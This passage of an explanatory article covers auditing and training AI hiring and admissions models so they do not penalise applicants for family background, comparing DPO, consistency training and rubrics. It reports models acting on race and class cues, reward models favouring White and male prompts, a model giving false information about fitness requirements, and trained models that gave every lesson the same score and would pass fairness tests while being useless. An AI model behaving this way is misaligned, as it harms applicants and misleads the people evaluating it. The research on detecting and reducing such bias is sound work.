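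Adding family background to these audits would help, but it would not isolate the effect of a cue. Suppose a tool advances 45% of applicants whose parents had professional jobs and 36% of the others. The audit would report a ratio of 0.8 whether the tool had used the parents' jobs or only the applicants' grades.

### What an outside auditor would need

To separate those explanations, an auditor needs four things from the employer or its supplier.

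- **Logs** that record which applications the model scored, when, and with which version and settings. Without them, an audit can get stuck on whether the software scored an applicant at all, as the Workday case has.
- **The exact prompt**, including standing instructions, any description of the company and anything stored in memory. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, details about the employer were enough to open racial gaps of about ten points.
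- **Outcomes**, meaning the model's score, the recruiter's decision and, for people who got the job, how well they did. The first two show whether recruiters follow the model, and job performance is necessary for an evidence reference.
- **Permission to run matched pairs** through the same system, on copies of real applications that never reach a recruiter.

The auditor also needs to know applicants' backgrounds. Some British employers already ask applicants what work the main earner in their household did when they were 14. An auditor could use these answers if the employer kept them separate from the application and never gave them to the model.

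Privacy is an obstacle, but OpenAI's study suggests a way to address it. Its researchers removed personal details from the chats, had a model calculate the totals, and checked that nothing in the published results could identify a user. An outside auditor could work inside an employer's systems with similar protections. Employers may now have more reason to agree because, as Mills reports, a Connecticut law has barred them since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

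With this access, the auditor could investigate the nine-point gap between 45% and 36% by rerunning the same applications with only the father's job changed. If that changed the selection rate by one point, most of the gap would have to come from other parts of the record, such as grades, schools and internships. The auditor could then change the school and the postcode, one at a time.

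## Training models not to draw the inference

Most employers can't edit a model's activations, so if a model marks an applicant down for their father's warehouse job, the usual remedy is for the developer to train the model differently. The training can aim to stop the model from stating what it infers about an applicant's family, from using that inference in its decisions, or from making the inference internally at all.

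A model that declines to guess a person's race may still act on cues such as dialect. OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet it showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models studied. A model may also make fair decisions and still have formed a view of the applicant. Gemma-3-12B approved mortgages at almost the same rate for Black and White names, but its activations still differed between them.

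An applicant needs the model to keep the inference out of its decisions. Training the model not to draw the inference at all would make it useless for contextual admissions and might backfire. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) describes a 2025 comparison of Llama 3 70B with and without alignment training, which developers use to make a model behave as they intend. When the context was ambiguous, the aligned version often failed to represent race in its early layers, which probably kept its safeguards from activating and let more bias through.

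### Examples of declining

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on questions that invite a guess, each paired with an answer that declines to make one. For example, the question might be what social class an applicant called Tranter comes from, and the answer might be "A surname isn't enough to tell." Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log P(answer given question).

If training raises the model's probability for the answer from 0.1 to 0.8, the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.2. Developers also need to include questions whose answers are in the record, such as what the father does for a living, or the model may learn to decline every question.

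*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a privacy defence meant to stop models from working out people's age, location or gender from what they write online. The method hides the most revealing details and uses an optimisation step to make the model refuse. On open models, it cut the accuracy of these inferences from around 50% to below 5%. A model that refuses gets no answers right, even if it could have inferred them, so the drop is evidence only about what the model will state.

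### Counterfactual data augmentation

This method trains the decision directly. The developer takes a record with a known correct decision, copies it, changes one cue in the copy and keeps the decision the same. With x for the original record, x′ for the copy and y for the decision, the loss is

−log P(y given x) − log P(y given x′).

One training pair could be two copies of the Tranter record, one with "Warehouse operative" as the father's job and the other with "Surgeon", both labelled "interview". The father's job doesn't predict the label within the pair, so training on it doesn't reward the model for using the job.

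Two problems remain. If past recruiters favoured boarding schools, the school still predicts the label until the developer swaps schools as well. If a recruiter rejected Tranter because of the father's job, both copies are labelled with that unfair rejection. The model then learns to treat the two copies alike, but it also learns to reject a good applicant whichever job the father has.

### Preference training

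Preference training shows the model two answers to the same prompt and teaches it to favour one. The most common version is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(chosen)/P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected)/P₀(rejected))]).

P is a probability under the model in training, and P₀ is the same probability under the frozen copy. The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. At the start the two copies are identical, so the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626.

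Paraschou and colleagues used DPO to reduce gender bias in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took their questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes about nine characteristics, including socioeconomic status. In one question, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good teacher. In one training pair, the chosen answer is "Not answerable" and the rejected answer is "The female teacher". In a second pair, the rejected answer is "The male teacher". Half the questions add evidence, such as bad reviews, and the chosen answer is then the one the evidence supports. Training on 7,694 pairs raised accuracy on new gender questions with no evidence from 88.6% to 99.4% for Mistral 7B, from 69.6% to 89.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 99.4% to 100% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

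Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, trained models on a task closer to screening applicants. The models read transcripts of American school lessons and rated the teaching from 1 to 7. Without this training, describing the teacher as better educated raised the instructional support rating of the same transcript by 0.50 points in GPT-5, 0.93 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.48 in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In a similar rating, running the same prompt twice changed the average by at most 0.05 points. Telling the model to consider only relevant information did little to reduce such effects in GPT-5, and the effect of the teacher's experience on the classroom management rating rose from 0.37 to 0.45 points.

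Their training method has four steps.

1. The model assesses a transcript with a cue in the prompt, such as a line about the teacher's long experience. This becomes the rejected answer.
2. The model assesses the same transcript without the cue. This becomes the chosen answer.
3. DPO teaches the model to prefer the chosen assessment even when the prompt contains the cue.
4. A second loss, on scores from human experts, keeps the ratings tied to the quality of the lesson.

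For Tranter, the chosen answer would be the assessment the model wrote when the father's job was deleted, and the rejected answer would be the one it wrote when the job was included.

Across four small open models, this training cut the effect of the teacher's experience by 84% on average. Fine-tuning on the experts' scores alone left the effect about the same in three models and raised it from 0.23 to 1.20 points in Llama 3.1 8B. DPO on the scores alone, without the written reasoning or the experts' loss, usually removed the effect, but in five of eight runs the model gave every lesson the same score. Such a model would pass any matched-pair test but be useless, so testers need to check accuracy as well as the score gap between matched pairs.

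The gain in accuracy was modest. Nam and Demszky report that correlation with the experts' ratings improved by 52% on average, but most of the improvement came from Llama 3.1 8B, where the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.21. In the other three models it rose by 0.02 or 0.03.

### Consistency training

DPO requires training data that marks which answer is better. Consistency training instead gives the model both prompts in a matched pair and rewards it for treating them alike. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this way on prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or White, or female or male.

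They built on GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and a reward model, a separate program trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores them. GRPO makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *BiasGRPO* (2026) uses GRPO to reduce bias, with a learned score for how biased each answer is. But GRPO never compares answers across the two halves of a pair, so it can miss bias when each answer looks fair by itself, as the explanations for Tamika Williams and Todd Baker did.

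The reward model can also introduce bias. Demir and colleagues had it score identical answers under both prompts, and it gave the higher score to the version with a White person in 69.0% of comparisons and to the version with a man in 73.8%. A constant bonus like this does no harm in GRPO, because it affects all 16 answers equally. But the reward model also gave slightly higher scores to answers that the model had written for the group in the prompt, which trains the model to tailor its answers to race and gender.

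The researchers tried four ways of adding a comparison between the two halves.

| Method | What the training encourages | Main remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| Response matching | Similar next-word probabilities under both prompts | Short remarks about race or gender, after which the answers drift apart |
| Reward symmetrisation | Answers with a high average score under the two prompts | Whole paragraphs of unrequested comment on race or gender |
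| Reward expectation matching | Equal average scores for the two groups' answers | Different advice, or talk of identity for one group only |
| Transformed reward expectation matching | Equal average scores when both groups' answers are scored under the same prompt | Mostly disclaimers and unrequested comment |

Averaging is a weak penalty. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, which beats an answer that scores 5 under both. Comparing the two groups' averages is also flawed because a reward model's scores under different prompts don't share a scale. The last method avoids this problem by rewriting each answer for the other person before scoring it.

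Suppose a careers chatbot gets the same question from a warehouse operative's child and a surgeon's child. Under the first child's prompt, the advice the model wrote for that child scores 6 on average, while the advice it wrote for the surgeon's child, with "surgeon" changed to "warehouse operative", scores 7. The loss is the sum of half the squared gap under each child's prompt, which for the first child is ½ × (6 − 7)² = 0.5. Training pushes both gaps towards zero, and two answers can differ in wording without penalty if they score equally well.

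By the end of training, ordinary GRPO had the lowest ratings on all four measures of fairness in written answers, and the transformed method had the highest overall rating. Three other language models gave the ratings, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only fair. All the methods kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

Response matching worked well for yes-or-no decisions but poorly for written advice. In one pair of prompts, a Black user and a White user asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The next-word probabilities were almost identical, but small differences added up over a long answer. The model told the White user that race had no bearing on saving, but it referred the Black user to Black-led institutions and mentioned that Black Americans are "underrepresented in retirement savings".

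### What would count as reliable

An employer needs the training to work on cases that were not among the training examples. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on one cue to family background and tested it on another, so the evidence on most of these requirements comes from studies of characteristics other than family background.

**From surnames to schools and relatives.** In the best available test, Nam and Demszky trained their models only on the teacher's experience and then tried other cues. The table shows how much each cue changed the rating for instructional support before and after training. A positive number means the model favoured the better-qualified teacher, or a White woman over a Black man.

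| Model | Experience (the cue used in training) | Formal education | Certification | Educational attainment | Race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.30 → 0.05 | 1.17 → 0.39 | 0.66 → 0.28 | 0.18 → −0.14 | −0.47 → −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.04 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 0.46 → 0.01 | 0.12 → 0.02 | −0.11 → −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.79 → 0.15 | 0.94 → 0.12 | 0.43 → 0.16 | 0.11 → 0.05 | −0.46 → −0.01 |
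| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 → 0.04 | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.32 → −0.17 | 0.01 → −0.27 | −0.11 → 0.04 |

The effect shrank in 11 of the 12 cases that involved education or certification. For race and gender, it shrank in three models and more than doubled in the fourth. Nam and Demszky suggest that experience, education and certification all work by making the teacher seem competent, so training on one carries over to the others. A famous school and a surgeon father might both work by making a person seem competent too, but a surname could work through different associations.

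Training on gender helped less with class. In Paraschou and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on socioeconomic questions that gave no evidence for an answer changed by about one percentage point in each of the three models, rising in two and falling in one. On similar questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell by 11.0 points in Mistral, 14.3 in Llama and 2.4 in Qwen. A developer who trains a model to be fair about race and gender therefore can't assume that it has become fair about class, or even that it hasn't got worse.

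In Tonneau and colleagues' comparison of cues, racial gaps measured with dialect went against those measured with most cues in six of nine combinations of model and task. Gaps measured with chat histories did so in five, while those measured with names rarely did. Retesting a trained model only with new names would probably miss such differences.

The evidence on how well this training works in realistic prompts is weak. The lesson transcripts were real, and Demir and colleagues took their prompts from public collections of ordinary requests, but neither study included the kind of employer details that produced racial gaps of about ten points in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. BBQ is a poor substitute, because ordinary GRPO left Demir and colleagues' model looking unbiased on it while the model's written answers got worse on every measure.

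None of the training experiments tested whether the training still works when the prompt includes labelled examples. The closest result is discouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed restraint in using social proxies, but no longer did so when Wu and Xiao added eighty past cases to the prompt. An employer that shows a model its previous hiring decisions would be doing much the same.

Light fine-tuning can be enough to undo the even-handedness a model has learned. Demir and colleagues' model was unhelpful at first, but its gaps were very small because its first fine-tuning used 10,000 prompts that didn't refer to people. Training it to be helpful widened the gaps, and all four consistency methods slowed the widening but didn't stop it. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) tested five AI tutors on simulated students who differed in gender, immigration background, first language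 or socioeconomic status. Reinforcement learning to improve teaching shifted bias between groups but did not remove it. An audit of a general model therefore doesn't cover a version that a company has since adapted.

Training should remove a bias without creating the opposite one, and two of the results in the table fail this requirement. After training, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly lower ratings to teachers with higher educational attainment. Llama had almost no gap before training and a gap of 0.27 points afterwards. Training may also explain why newer models favoured Black and female names in the hiring audits.

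To preserve legitimate uses of race and gender, Demir and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of prompts and applied the consistency methods only where neither should make a difference. The models could still use a person's group when it mattered, for example to name notable female filmmakers, and the quality of such answers stayed close to its starting level. But the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as approving a loan, was as large as under ordinary GRPO. The transformed method also got fewer questions right than ordinary GRPO when the correct answer required treating groups differently. So far, no method has both preserved legitimate uses and kept decisions equal across groups.

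To test directly for family background, researchers could train a model on pairs that differ in surname, then measure how much schools and fathers' jobs affect its decisions, using a margin fixed in advance. If the father's job moved Tranter's score by 4 points before training and 3.8 after, the model would have learned something about surnames but very little about family background.

### When ignoring a difference is the mistake

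Wang and colleagues argue that fairness research has treated nearly every difference between groups as bias. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 are based on the idea that a fair model ignores group membership. But some differences between groups are real, and Claude falsely told users that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. Wang and colleagues also found that prompting a model to remove bias from its answer, a common remedy, can make such errors worse.

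They propose two measures. DiffAware is the share of questions calling for different treatment on which the model picks the right group. CtxtAware is the share of warranted choices among those correct picks and any choices between groups on questions that call for equal treatment. Suppose an admissions office makes contextual offers, and a tester writes 1,000 questions where its rules favour the applicant from the weaker school and 1,000 where the school should make no difference. If the model picks the right applicant in 600 of the former and prefers one applicant in 200 of the latter, the two scores are

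DiffAware = 600/1,000 = 0.60

CtxtAware = 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75.

A model that had learned to treat everyone the same would pass every matched-pair test and score zero on DiffAware.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that poor scores may reflect a habit of equal treatment, which is an easier rule to apply, rather than missing knowledge. They had ten models decide whether group membership should matter in a given case before answering the question. This two-step prompt gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, beating prompts that defined the principles or asked the model to reconsider. The result suggests that an admissions office could recover some legitimate uses without retraining the model, but giving the models the correct answer to the first step did not always improve the final decision and sometimes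 made it worse.

Some of these "correct" answers depend on values. One test marks a model wrong for denying that there should be an effort to recruit more Black university teachers. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject that scoring, and Wang and colleagues accept that users may choose only the tests whose values they share. People disagree about family background in the same way. A model that gives extra credit to a Millbrook pupil could be following a university's policy or breaking an employer's policy.

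Developers' published rules leave much of this open. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for model behaviour, includes the aim of preventing serious harm to "users or others", which covers job applicants. OpenAI's "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" (October 2026) reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these values settles whether a model may consider a father's job, so the answer would depend heavily on the employer's instructions and the model's judgement. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to refuse to help with illegal discrimination against users based on protected characteristics, but an applicant is usually not the user, and class is often not a protected characteristic.

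### Restricting the judgement to a rubric

An employer can also leave the model as it is and ask it to fill in a fixed list of criteria about Tranter, rather than asking whether to interview Tranter. A simple formula then turns the answers into a score. Isley, Gaebler and Goel, in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested this on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy.

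They treated the admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20, as correct. Then they added a bias by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount. They trained one set of statistical models to predict the biased scores from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a document. For this kind of bias, they show that

model's bias = original bias + 2b × d,

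where d is how much the estimated probability that an applicant is male rises when a female version of an application becomes a male one. For the embeddings, d was 0.912 and the original bias was −0.67, slightly against men. With b at 1, the formula gives a bias of about 1.15 points in favour of men. With b at 2.5, a policy of admitting the top 20% would have admitted almost no women.

A model could still predict gender with an AUC of 81.2% after names, pronouns and other signs of gender were removed from the applications, so the biased scores still influenced its predictions. Averaging the predictions for a male and a female version of each application removed the measured bias, but produced a weaker class with fewer women than the rubric did. The original model's slight bias against men came from the embeddings, not from the officers, and correcting for it penalised women who deserved their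 scores.

The rubric had 396 criteria, including grades in particular courses, years of work in each sector, the clarity of the essays and the strength of the references. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series filled it in. Predictions based on the rubric showed virtually no gender bias at any value of b and produced the best and most gender-balanced classes of the methods compared.

The result may not carry over to family background. The rubric leaves out gender, but it includes the rank of an applicant's previous institutions, which carries information about family wealth. If the analysis used class instead of gender, d would no longer be close to zero, and past prejudice against poorer applicants could return through that criterion. Isley and colleagues similarly warn that if women do more public service, a formula fitted to biased scores can undervalue it. Some criteria also leave room for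 judgement, and a model that grades Tranter's essay could still be influenced by the father's job. The employer should run matched pairs on those criteria separately.

For a decision that an employer makes thousands of times, a rubric still has a clear advantage over retraining. Someone has to write down each factor, and anyone can ask why it is there. The result is also consistent with Wu and Xiao's finding that stating the scoring rule in the prompt removed Sonnet's excess reliance on worthless proxies. But a rubric takes much more preparation, and it can't help with open-ended tasks such as careers advice, where nobody can list the relevant factors in advance. A group-neutral rubric also rules out contextual offers. An admissions office that wants to make such offers could add the average results of the applicant's school as a criterion and set its weight by policy, instead of leaving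 a model to infer what a name like Millbrook implies.
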